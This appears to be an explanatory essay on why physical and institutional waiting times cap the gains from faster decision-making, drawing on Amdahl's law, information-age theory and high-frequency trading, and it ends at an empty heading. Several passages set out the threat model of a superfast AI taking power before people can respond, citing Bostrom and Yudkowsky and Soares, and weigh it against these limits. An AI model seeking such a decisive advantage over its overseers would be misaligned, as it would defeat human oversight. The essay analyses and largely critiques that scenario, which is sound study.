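# When the pace of the world limits the value of fast decisions

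## What a fast decision needs from the world

A decision produces results only after someone or something has carried it out and the world has responded. Deciding faster therefore helps a great deal in some settings and hardly at all in others. A trading program can receive a new price and send an order within a few microseconds (millionths of a second). The exchange fills the order almost at once, and a rival who needs a full millisecond misses the deal. Suppose the same program handled purchasing for a furniture company and ordered ten thousand table legs from a factory abroad, which took six months to arrive. A purchasing manager who spent a whole afternoon on the order would have had the legs at practically the same time.

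Anyone who hands decisions to software has a practical reason to ask how much fast reactions help. The question is also central to a dispute about whether an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people could take power before they had time to respond.

### The decision cycle

A decision cycle is one full round of observing, deciding, acting and seeing the result. It closely resembles the loop that the American fighter pilot John Boyd drew up for combat. Decision time, *d*, runs from receiving information to choosing an action. Waiting time, *w*, is the time it then takes to carry out the action and get a result that the decider can use. The whole cycle lasts *d* + *w*.

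For the trading program, both parts are tiny. For the table legs, *w* is about 180 days, so it makes no visible difference whether *d* is an afternoon or a microsecond.

How long *w* lasts depends on what the decider wants to find out. The factory confirms the order by email within minutes, but the company learns only that the factory has taken the job. Finding out whether the legs fit takes six months, and finding out whether customers like the tables takes longer. Quick acknowledgements can make a setting look responsive even when the results that would improve the next decision take much longer to arrive.

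### Three things that "clock speed" runs together

People use "environmental clock speed" to describe how quickly an industry, a market or a battlefield changes, how quickly anyone can act in it, and how quickly results come back. These speeds often differ within the same setting. The weather over an orchard changes by the hour, and the grower can plant a new variety of apple in an afternoon, but learning how well it crops takes years.

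In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) contrast the environments in which most AI agents learn, which change only when the agent acts, with real-time environments, which change regardless. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) measures deliberation by the number of steps the environment takes while the agent decides, rather than in seconds. By that measure, ten minutes spent on a move in postal chess count as no delay, while ten seconds spent on a falling Tetris piece can lose the game.

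Tetris also shows that acting takes time. A model has time to compare placements while the piece is high above the stack, as *Realtime-Bench* (2026) points out, but when the piece is lower, the model has to cut its thinking short so that it can still move the piece into place before it lands.

The time needed to act and the time needed to get results add up to *w*. The rate of change doesn't lengthen the cycle, but it determines how much each second of the cycle matters. A quick decider gains most where the setting changes fast and the waits are short, as on a financial exchange. Where the setting changes fast and the waits are long, the situation may have changed by the time an action takes effect, even if the decision was instant.

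### Fast decisions and good decisions

Reaction speed means only that *d* is short. A coin toss has excellent reaction speed.

Tests of AI systems have often failed to separate speed from quality. Many game evaluations pause while the model works out its move, which, as *The World Won't Wait* (2026) notes, removes the consequences of being slow. When the game keeps running, speed and quality can conflict. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested current models on tasks in League of Legends, a fast team battle game. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 16.67 seconds per request at high reasoning effort and 7.47 seconds at low effort. At low effort it gave 43.9 responses per episode instead of 27.1, and its success rate rose from 16.7% to 25.0%. DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash was faster still, at 2.81 seconds per request and 89.8 responses per episode, but it succeeded only 5.6% of the time.

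Even the comparison between the two Astra settings is muddier than it looks, since a lower effort setting changes how the model reasons as well as how long it takes. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, found a cleaner way to pull the two apart. Their main test was a simple shooting scene in the game Doom, which advances 35 times a second whether or not the player has chosen. They compared three players:

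- a script that reads the enemies' exact positions and acts with no added delay;
- a small neural network that learned by imitating the script, and that works from short descriptions of the scene;
- the same script with a handicap: before every move it sends a request to the network's server, waits for the answer, throws the answer away and plays its own move.

The handicapped script makes the same choices as the undelayed script, but at the network's pace. The gap between the two scripts therefore measures the loss from lateness, and the gap between the handicapped script and the network measures the loss from worse choices. The two gaps add up to the network's total shortfall relative to the undelayed script.

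On one computer, across three studies, lateness lowered shooting accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points and worse choices lowered it by 6.3 to 8.6. On a second computer, which read almost every step of the game, lateness no longer reduced accuracy, but worse choices still lowered it by 5.6 points. Retraining the network on situations from its own play recovered about 3 points on each machine. It could not fix lateness, which would require faster computing or a policy that allows for delay.

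Shin and colleagues also built a simulated conveyor belt on which the system had 400 milliseconds to decide where to send each part. Once the delay exceeded that deadline, the difference in quality disappeared, because a good choice is worth no more than a bad one after the part has gone by. These experiments used small systems with scripted teachers, so the percentages will not apply to other AI systems, but the logic of the comparison should.

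Quality and speed also trade off within a single system, because more search tends to produce a better move but takes longer. Schneider and colleagues trained agents on the arcade games Frogger and Snake to manage this trade-off by reasoning for longer when the benefit outweighs the missed opportunities and acting quickly otherwise. On average, their agents earned 33% more reward than the strongest rival method on familiar kinds of task and 55% more on unfamiliar ones.

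### How fast an AI thinks

Claims that machines think thousands of times faster than people usually start from hardware. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the standard version. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If it took a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike, a machine switching a billion times a second could still do the work of a million spikes each second, making it 10,000 times faster than the neuron. This argument is about what is physically possible with existing transistors, not how present AI systems run.

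A chip's clock rate is a poor guide to how fast an AI can make a decision. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post, estimates the speed of a language model on the A100, an older Nvidia chip whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. A language model does most of its work by multiplying large tables of numbers. On the A100, each multiplication took at least 4.5 microseconds, and one that made good use of the hardware took about 100. The model had to do about 200 of these in sequence to produce a single token, which is a word or a piece of one. Each token therefore took about 20 milliseconds, or 28 million clock ticks. At that rate the model produced 50 tokens a second, not far from the speed at which people read. Newer chips have changed these numbers, but a model still has to finish each token before it can start on the next.

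Special hardware could shorten the chain. In the discussion below the post, an engineer who works on AI chips argued that a machine with its own circuit for every connection in the network might run about a million times faster than a brain, though it would need an enormous amount of silicon. The engineer doubted that anyone would want it for a robot, since no motor could move that fast and no camera could gather enough light for a new picture that quickly.

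Today's systems decide at very different speeds. The small network in the Doom experiment typically decided in about 2 milliseconds, while GPT-6 Astra at high effort took nearly 17 seconds to decide in League of Legends, almost eight thousand times as long.

AI developers can more easily increase the number of copies. The chip that produced 50 tokens a second in one sequence could work on many other requests in the same 20 milliseconds. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Someone who works at ten times the normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching together find it only a little sooner than one would. Copies greatly increase the amount of work a system can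 do at once, but they have much less effect on *d* for any single decision.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a future AI that runs as millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit the AI.

### People as statues

The argument for a sudden AI takeover from speed rests on a picture. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine having a mind that runs at 10,000 times human speed, in a passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces. A friend drops a teacup. The cup drifts towards the carpet for hours while the friend's body slowly sets into a "frozen oops". (A fall of one metre takes a little under half a second, so an hour and a quarter would be nearer the mark, but the picture survives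 the correction.)

In its strongest form, the argument is that such a mind gets through 27 years of thinking in one calendar day. If people notice something odd in the morning and call a meeting for the afternoon, it has had years to work out what the meeting might decide and prepare a response to each possibility. It never sleeps, and it can copy itself. People would be practically unable to interfere. The mind would not need to be wiser than they are, because human groups have repeatedly used modest leads in science, technology and planning to dominate their neighbours; the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives the Spanish conquistadors as its example. A mind with such a large lead in time could gain what Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Whether a lead is large enough always depends on the opposition,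 and the forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have given someone control of the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

The objection is that this mind must still wait for trucks, cells and committees. In Bostrom's story the cup falls so slowly that the fast mind has time to order a replacement before it lands. But the new cup comes by van. If delivery takes two days, the mind waits for what feels like 55 years. Its speed has done nothing to the van, and the same goes for a cell culture that needs a week to grow or a planning committee that meets once a month. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement grants part of this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*: for a sufficiently fast thinker, the bottleneck is likely to become how quickly it can act, how quickly it can take in information and how long its plans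 take to play out. (The supplement goes on to argue that clever thinking can remove much of the wait, a belief that the writer Kevin Kelly calls "thinkism".)

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, describes hypothetical digital minds for whom the physical world would seem to slow down tremendously as they sped up. It also says that an AI might propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but that confirming them would take as long as it takes for chemical reactions to happen and heavy objects to be moved.

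The strongest form of the objection concerns people as well as deliveries. If a plan needs fifty deliveries, and each must arrive before the mind can place the next order, then at two days each the plan takes a hundred days. People carry on with their lives at their ordinary pace during that time, and on any day a supplier may ask what the goods are for.

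## How waiting time caps the gain from faster decisions

A person who spent an hour on each of the fifty orders would finish in about 102 days, while the fast mind would take 100. Someone who spent two days on each order would need 200 days. The fast mind has much of an advantage only over the second person. The value of deciding faster depends on how long the slow decisions take compared with the wait.

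### The ceiling

A decision cycle lasts *d* + *w*. Making decisions *s* times faster cuts *d* to *d*/*s* and leaves *w* as it was, so the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

(*d* + *w*) / (*d*/*s* + *w*)

As *s* grows, *d*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches (*d* + *w*)/*w*, which equals 1 + *d*/*w*. The speed-up can't exceed this limit, even if decisions take no time.

The table works this out for a one-day decision followed by a month's wait, and for a one-month decision followed by a day's wait.

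| How much faster the decisions are | Speed-up when *d* = 1 day, *w* = 30 days | Speed-up when *d* = 30 days, *w* = 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.02 | 1.94 |
| 30 times | 1.03 | 15.5 |
| 1,000 times | 1.03 | 30.1 |
| No limit | 1.03 | 31 |

If a decision takes one day and the supplier then takes 30 days to deliver, making the decision a thousand times faster shortens the 31-day cycle by about one day. If the supplier delivered in 15 days instead, the cycle would run nearly twice as fast with no change to the decisions.

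In the second case, faster decisions help a lot at first. The speed-up reaches half its ceiling when *s* equals *d*/*w*, which is 30 here, and each further increase in *s* adds less. If an AI thinks a million times faster than a person instead of a thousand times faster, the speed-up rises only from 30.1 to 31.0, which hardly changes the finishing date.

### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists call this ceiling Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967) argued against the view that computing could advance only by joining many processors together. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in production runs managed data, a share that had barely changed in ten years. This "housekeeping" seemed to be sequential, meaning that extra processors could not share it. Amdahl thought a specialised system might halve it but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. With a fifth of the original work still sequential,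 the whole job could run at most five times faster, and Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times.

The 1967 paper contains no equations, but *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) gives the usual formula, in which the greatest possible speed-up is 1 divided by the fraction of the work that is sequential. In a decision cycle, waiting takes the place of the sequential work and makes up *w*/(*d* + *w*) of the cycle, so the greatest possible speed-up is again 1 + *d*/*w*.

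A faster processor would have sped up Amdahl's sequential work, because that work was still computing, but it would not speed up a delivery van. Amdahl recommended using faster processors.

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a shopping trip. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour. The whole trip now takes an hour and 12 minutes, which is 2.5 times faster, and no vehicle could make it more than three times faster.

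In this example the travel speeds up and the choosing stays slow. A fast-thinking AI speeds up the choosing instead. A shopper who chose everything instantly but kept the horse would still be out for two hours, and the trip would be only 1.5 times faster.

### Projects with many steps

Repeating the cycle doesn't change the speed-up. Twelve rounds of a one-day decision and a 30-day wait take 372 days. Making each decision a thousand times faster cuts the total to about 360 days, a speed-up of 1.03.

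Most projects also have several things going on at once, and then the total depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Suppose that the furniture company wants to launch a new table, and that two chains of work have to finish before it can:

- **The table:** 10 days to design it, 20 days waiting for a prototype, 5 days to revise the design and 60 days waiting for the factory, or 95 days in all.
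- **The catalogue:** 100 days to write and lay it out and 10 days at the printer, or 110 days in all.

The catalogue is the critical path, so the launch takes 110 days. The company then brings in an AI that does all the designing and writing a thousand times faster. The catalogue is now ready in just over 10 days, nearly 11 times faster than before. But the table still takes 80 days, because its two waits come one after the other, and it has become the critical path. The launch as a whole is only 1.4 times faster, so a manager who measured the catalogue team alone would greatly overstate the gain.

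A project takes at least as long as its longest chain of waits, no matter how fast the planner decides. The planner can shorten that chain by changing the plan so that it needs fewer rounds or starts some waits at the same time.

### A six-week delay that costs three days

The critical path also determines which delays matter. If the printer had taken an extra month to print the AI's catalogue, the launch date would not have moved, because the catalogue had about 70 days to spare.

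A forecast about AI development looks like a case of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a language model learns to predict text. He put the delay at at least six weeks, from November to January, and called it "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

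The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added the delay to its model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The 42 days lost at one stage therefore delay the later milestone by only about a twentieth of that time.

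The main reason is probably that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. In most simulations with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the majority of progress towards human-level AI comes from better software. Researchers can keep improving the software while they wait for the training run, which then uses the better methods. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes this kind of catch-up under a temporary cap on how well pretrained models may predict text. Unless the cap also covered research into better methods, unused improvements would accumulate, and a company that later abandoned the cap could quickly return to near its earlier course. Companies could also keep improving their existing models through post-training, the training that follows pretraining.

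So the estimate illustrates critical-path reasoning only loosely. In the model, pretraining doesn't have 39 days to spare, but other work partly makes up for the lost time, which a strict chain of steps would not allow. The estimate also doesn't test Amdahl's ceiling, because it concerns a slower stage rather than faster decisions.

The same model's results for "waiting periods" are a closer parallel to *w*. During a waiting period, which recurs with every new AI model, a company may not use the new model for research into more capable ones. Lifland reports that a 14-day wait, if companies kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A two-week wait in every round therefore postpones these milestones far more than a single six-week delay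 does.

Even then, the total delay is shorter than the sum of the waits. If each generation of models were needed to build the next, a 60-day wait would delay ten generations by 600 days. Using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* how much such a wait would delay superintelligence. They explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. All these figures share the weaknesses of one forecasting model, and its makers describe many of its settings as intuitive guesses.

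### More projects, or one project sooner

Latency is the time one job takes from start to finish, and throughput is the number of jobs finished in a given period. Amdahl's ceiling, applied to a decision cycle, limits how much latency can fall, but throughput can improve by much more.

In the earlier example of a one-day decision followed by a 30-day wait, a purchasing manager can start a new order every day while waiting for the previous ones to arrive. The manager then has 31 orders in progress and completes one a day. A manager who decides a thousand times faster can complete a thousand a day, if the factories can fill them. Throughput rises a thousandfold, but each order arrives only a day sooner.

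Running more copies of an AI has much the same effect. A thousand copies can manage a thousand projects, but if the second order in a project depends on the result of the first, the other 999 copies can't get the second order placed any sooner. Copies also get in each other's way. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and do only 1.8 times the work, partly because each would sometimes have to wait while the other used the memory.

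### Bigger problems in the same time

Gustafson objected that Amdahl's law holds the size of the job fixed, which people rarely do. Scientists who get a more powerful computer usually run a more detailed simulation and wait about as long as before. The parallel part of the work grows with the computer's power, while the sequential part, such as loading the program, stays roughly the same.

Gustafson's evidence came from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. On three practical problems (stresses in a beam, waves on a surface and unstable fluid flow), the sequential part took 0.4% to 0.8% of the running time. Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of about 110 to 200 for those fractions, but the Sandia team reported 1,016 to 1,021. They obtained these figures by enlarging the problem along with the machine and comparing the running time with the time a single processor would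 have needed for the enlarged problem.

Gustafson's argument, applied to decisions, is that a fast thinker will use the time to think more. If a decision takes one day and the wait is 30 days, an AI that works a thousand times faster could still take the full day and put a thousand days' thought into the order. An ordinary thinker would need 1,030 days for the same cycle, so the speed-up by Gustafson's measure is 33 rather than 1.03.

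The value of getting more done in the same time depends on the problem. A finer grid makes a fluid simulation more accurate, so the Sandia team had a good use for every extra processor. With a thousand days to think about table legs, any thought after the first afternoon would probably be wasted. Planning a difficult experiment falls in between, since a better plan might save a whole round of waiting. But the order still takes a month to arrive. Gustafson showed that a faster worker can get much more done in a fixed time, but Amdahl's limit still applies to anyone who needs one particular result by a particular date.

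### When the wait is somebody else's decision

Much of what a buyer counts as waiting time, *w*, is other people's decision time, which AI could also shorten. An order can sit in a supplier's inbox, then wait for a credit check and a manager's signature, before anyone cuts a piece of wood.

Suppose that 24 of the 30 days are spent on other people's decisions and six on making and moving the goods. If the buyer alone decides a thousand times faster, the speed-up is still 1.03. If everyone decides a thousand times faster, the order takes just over six days instead of 31, a speed-up of about 5.1. In general, if *w* consists of *u* days of other people's decisions and *v* days of physical work, speeding up all the decisions raises the ceiling from 1 + *d*/*w* to 1 + (*d* + *u*)/*v*.

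This is a serious reply, because it means today's waits overstate the limit in a world where AI is everywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement describes a civilisation of brilliant minds running at 10,000 times human speed, who would see that waiting for experiments was their main bottleneck and work to reduce it. They also wouldn't have to wait a week for a colleague to reply.

A single fast AI among people is in a weaker position because it can't shorten *u* by deciding faster. The supplier has to choose to automate. Many suppliers would, since a firm that answers in seconds will win business from one that takes a week. Others deliberately keep a delay so that someone has time to check the order or object to it, and they have the least reason to drop that delay for a customer they distrust.

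Most of the gain comes from automating the second half of those 24 days. If other people automate only the first half, the speed-up is 1.7, and automating the rest raises it to 5.1.

Economists have similarly concluded that "weak links" hold back the output of whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over from people. The effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is above 1, increasing one input indefinitely can raise output without limit. When σ is below 1, as Jones and Tonetti assume in their slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), scarce inputs cause output to level off, and when σ is zero, the scarcest input alone determines output. Amdahl's law corresponds to a σ of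 one half if the inputs are the speeds of the different steps and the output is the speed of the whole job. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only once automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI company heads to this point, and cites Jones and Tonetti's projection that output will be only 4% higher by 2040. Jones also warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers forward, because someone who wants to do harm may need to break only one link.

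## How the rate of change decides what a delay costs

Amdahl's ceiling sets the maximum number of days the furniture company can save by deciding faster, but the value of each saved day depends on how quickly customers' tastes change. If customers want the same tables on Tuesday as on Monday, a manager loses almost nothing by waiting until Tuesday to place an order. But Monday's sales figures would be useless by Tuesday if tastes changed by the hour.

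### A situation that drifts

Suppose the company sells 1,000 tables in an average month. A rival's sale, a magazine article or a spell of bad weather pushes demand up or down, but each effect fades and demand moves back toward its average. Mathematicians call this pattern an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. *Sampling for Remote Estimation through Queues* (Ornee and Sun, 2019) lists interest rates, exchange rates and the movements of drones among the things this process can describe.

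The correlation time, *τ*, measures how slowly the pushes fade. After one correlation time, about 37% of a push is left. If *τ* is 30 days and the company is selling 100 tables a month more than average today, the best forecast for 30 days from now is 37 more than average. After any time *t*, the fraction left is e^(−*t*/*τ*), where e is about 2.718.

New pushes arrive in the meantime, so the forecast will usually be somewhat wrong. Statisticians measure variation by squaring the distances from the average, and the fraction has to be squared as well. Information of age *t* therefore predicts a share

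e^(−2*t*/*τ*)

of the variation. When *t* and *τ* are both 30 days, that share is only 14%.

The same formula can measure how much old information is worth to a decision-maker. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (Moeller and Krishnamachari, 2026) studies repeated decisions in which the loss grows with the square of the error and the decisions don't affect how the situation develops. With no current information, the best anyone can do is plan for the average, which causes some loss. Complete information would remove all of this loss if it were up to date, and removes a share e^(−2*t*/*τ*) of it at age *t*.

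Suppose the company takes a day to decide and can then change its output immediately. If the correlation time is 30 days, day-old information predicts 94% of the variation, so an AI that decides instantly raises the share from 94% to 100%. If the correlation time is one hour, day-old information predicts almost none of the variation, so deciding instantly raises the share from almost zero to 100%.

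In practice the company can't change its output immediately. Information is useful only if it predicts the situation when the action takes effect, so the time needed to act counts toward the information's age. If the factory needs 20 days to change its output, the information is 21 days old by then with the one-day decision and 20 days old with the instant one. At a correlation time of 30 days, the instant decision raises the share from 25% to 26%.

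| Correlation time | Immediate action, one-day decision | Immediate action, instant decision | 20-day action, one-day decision | 20-day action, instant decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 day | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 days | 82% | 100% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 30 days | 94% | 100% | 25% | 26% |
| 1 year | 99.5% | 100% | 89.1% | 89.6% |

Faster change always makes a fast decision more valuable when action is immediate, but not when action takes 20 days. In that case, the gain from removing the one-day delay peaks at only 1.8 percentage points, at a correlation time of about 41 days. The gain is smaller if the situation changes more slowly, because day-old information is then nearly as good as new. It is also smaller if the situation changes much faster, because even new information is out of date before the tables are ready.

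The company would gain far more by speeding up the factory. With a correlation time of 30 days, cutting the factory's time from 20 days to 10 would raise the share from 25% to 48%, even if the manager still took a day to decide.

The wait for a result also matters, because the information is already old when the next decision begins. A manager who gets sales figures a month late starts with month-old information, no matter how quickly the manager reads them.

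### Fast parts and slow parts

Most situations have more than one correlation time. Moeller and Krishnamachari give the example of two computer servers whose average workload changes slowly while the difference between their workloads changes quickly. An old workload report can still be useful for planning total capacity when it is useless for deciding which server should take the next job.

If the parts change independently, the value of an old but complete report is the weighted average of the shares of value that each part keeps. Suppose that half of what matters to a decision has a correlation time of 30 days and the other half has a correlation time of one hour. Day-old information keeps 47% of its value. Cutting the delay to 12 hours raises this to just 48%, but cutting it to one minute raises it to 98%. A company that saw no benefit from a modest cut in delay could easily conclude,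 wrongly, that a large cut wouldn't help either.

Another way to decide faster is to use less information. Suppose the company has two similar but unrelated shops and wants to estimate their average sales. It can have one shop's figure now, or both shops' figures after a delay. Moeller and Krishnamachari calculate that the single fresh figure gives the better estimate once the pair is more than about 0.35 correlation times old, or a little over ten days if *τ* is 30 days. (Combining the fresh figure with the old ones would be at least as good as either option.) Complete information is worth a longer wait when decisions have to fit together closely, as when several people draw on one shared budget.

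The formula also depends on the pull back towards the average. *Information Latency* (Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) shows that with this pull, uncertainty about the present grows quickly at first as information ages, then levels off. Without it, uncertainty keeps growing in proportion to the delay.

Even with the pull, the formula describes an average over many occasions, and uncertainty can behave differently after an unusual observation. Subedi and Shrestha give the example of a lender who sees that a borrower has fallen behind on payments. For a short time, the lender can be fairly sure that the borrower is still in trouble. Later, recovery and continued trouble are both plausible, so the lender's uncertainty peaks. Later still, the old observation hardly matters, and the lender can rely on the fact that most borrowers pay on time.

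### The age of information

Engineers who design networks of sensors and machines have studied the problems caused by old information in detail. They define the *age of information* as the current time minus the time stamp on the newest report received. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) traces the original motivation for this work to safety messages between cars. A car that sends its position too rarely leaves nearby cars with old information. If it sends too often, the messages queue up in the network and are already old when they arrive.

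An AI that asked for reports more often could end up with an older picture of the world, because the reports would wait longer in a queue. *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (Luo, Delfani and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a simple queue in which reports arrive at random times and a single server handles them in order. Suppose each report takes a minute to handle on average. If one report is sent every two minutes on average, the newest report received is 3.5 minutes old on average. If nine are sent every ten minutes, that age rises to just over 10 minutes.

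Irregular reports are also worse than regular ones. Subedi and Shrestha compare a satellite that passes over a place every eight days with one that passes at uneven intervals averaging eight days. Someone who checks at a random moment finds that the regular satellite's latest picture is four days old on average. If the gaps are completely random, the average age is eight days, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

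Someone who can watch the situation directly doesn't need a fixed schedule. For a drifting process like the demand for tables, Ornee and Sun prove that the best policy is to wait until the last report has arrived and then send a new one as soon as the receiver's estimate is wrong by more than a set amount.

A person or machine may be unable to act on information that has already arrived. Luo and colleagues point out that a report may be worth little if it arrives when nobody can use it, even though it lowers the measured age of the information. *Semantics in Actuation Systems* (Nikkhah, Ephremides and Pappas, 2026) therefore measures the age of the information behind the most recent action. In one of its models, new reports and permissions to act both arrive at random, and each new report replaces the previous one.

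If a report comes every two days on average and permission every ten, the information behind the latest action is 11 days old on average. Daily reports would reduce this to 10 days, the lowest that faster reporting can achieve in a model that advances one day at a time. Permission every five days, with reports still coming every two, would reduce it to 6 days. A committee that meets rarely has much the same effect as the slow factory, because people who wait for its approval gain little from knowing things sooner.

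Sending fewer messages can even work better. Nikkhah, Ephremides and Pappas (2026), in *When Fresh Information Is Not Enough*, consider a device that can act only when its battery has some charge. A sender that knows the battery's state can make the device's actions more timely with fewer messages than one that transmits constantly, although the device's information may then be older.

### When a tiny lead takes the whole prize

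In the drift model, a very short delay loses very little of the information's value. Even if a situation changes extremely fast, with a correlation time of one second, a delay of ten microseconds loses only about 0.002%. But if the first to act takes the whole prize, the same delay can lose all of it.

Races like this happen all day on financial exchanges. Suppose a trader has offered to sell a share for £10.00, and public news then makes it worth £10.01. The offer stands until the trader cancels it. The first buyer to accept it makes a penny, and other buyers make nothing, even if they saw the news at the same moment. The trader is also racing to cancel the offer before anyone accepts it. Economists call the winning buyer's profit latency arbitrage.

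Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race on the design of the exchanges, which treat time as continuous and handle orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Even if every firm saw the same news at the same instant and had the same equipment, one order would still come first. They estimated that a single pair of investments, futures on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks it, offered about $75 million a year in profits from being first.

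Faster equipment does not eliminate these profits. The slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, which summarise the 2015 study, describe them as seemingly constant. Firms keep paying for speed because a firm that stops loses its share of the profits to the others.

For years nobody could measure the races properly, because the usual market data record only successful orders and so leave out the losers. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. A summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, counts 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days.

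Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most commonly, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The margins were so small that in about 4% of races the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, and won only because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. The races made up about 22% of trading in these shares, by value or volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

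Each race was worth only about £2 on average, and about a fifth showed a loss when the researchers checked the price one second later. But 537 races a day in a single company's shares add up to more than £1,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The London measurements are direct, but the worldwide figure assumes that other exchanges resemble London in 2015.

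A slight lead can earn less than this, even when one firm takes all the business. In Subedi and Shrestha's model of competing lenders, the lender with the lowest costs, including the risk of using old information, wins the customer. But it has to charge slightly less than its closest rival could, so it earns only the difference between their costs, which may be tiny if its information is only slightly fresher. On the exchange, by contrast, the seller fixed the price before the news came out, so the winner keeps the whole gain.

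### Slowing the market's clock

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together at a single price. Orders that arrive early in the interval would get no advantage over orders that arrive late.

In the earlier example, a trader whose £10.00 offer is out of date would usually have time to cancel it before the auction. If the trader fails to cancel, several buyers may want the share. Arriving first no longer helps them, so they have to outbid one another. This pushes the price towards £10.01, and the trader who made the offer receives most of the gain.

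When trades take place in an auction every tenth of a second, a firm that is ten microseconds faster than its rival can benefit only if news breaks so late in the interval that the faster firm can still get an order in and the slower one can't. The interval contains 100,000 microseconds, so this happens for about one piece of news in 10,000. The auction doesn't change how long each firm takes to decide. It makes them all wait the same short time, which hardly matters to someone who plans to hold the shares for a year.

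Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce what investors pay to trade by 17%, because traders who offer prices would no longer charge extra to cover the risk of losing a race. They based this figure on profits in existing races, not on data from an exchange that had ended latency arbitrage.

Deliberate delay can also protect people outside the stock market. An insurer with live data on a customer's health could raise the price or cancel the policy as soon as the customer became ill. Subedi and Shrestha show that making the insurer wait for the data can leave the customer better off, although an enforceable rule against using the data this way would work at least as well.

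### Measuring an industry's clockspeed

Most companies fall somewhere between the furniture maker, whose demand changes gradually, and the trader, who has to act before others do. Moving first may win customers from rivals, but the rivals can usually catch up. Researchers have therefore asked whether companies that decide quickly do better, and whether this depends on how fast their industry changes.

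Researchers often call an industry's rate of change *industry clockspeed*. Mendelson and Pillai (1999) developed a measure of it using data from the electronics industry. The measure combines demand factors, such as how quickly customers move on to new products, with supply factors, such as how quickly the prices of parts change. After allowing for product complexity and other differences, they found that companies in faster-changing parts of the industry took less time to develop products and reach steady production, and reorganised more often.

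Other researchers measure the rate of change by surveying managers. In *Deciding Fast*, Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020) asked managers to mark on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with six statements. These covered how often a company had to change its marketing, how soon products became obsolete, and how easily managers could predict demand, customers' preferences and competitors' actions.

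Neither method measures a correlation time. An industry that scores six out of seven for change might have a correlation time of a month or a year, so nobody can use the score in the formula to calculate the loss from a week's delay. The survey also mixes speed with unpredictability. Fashion changes quickly, but much of the change is seasonal, so companies can plan for it.

### Do faster companies do better?

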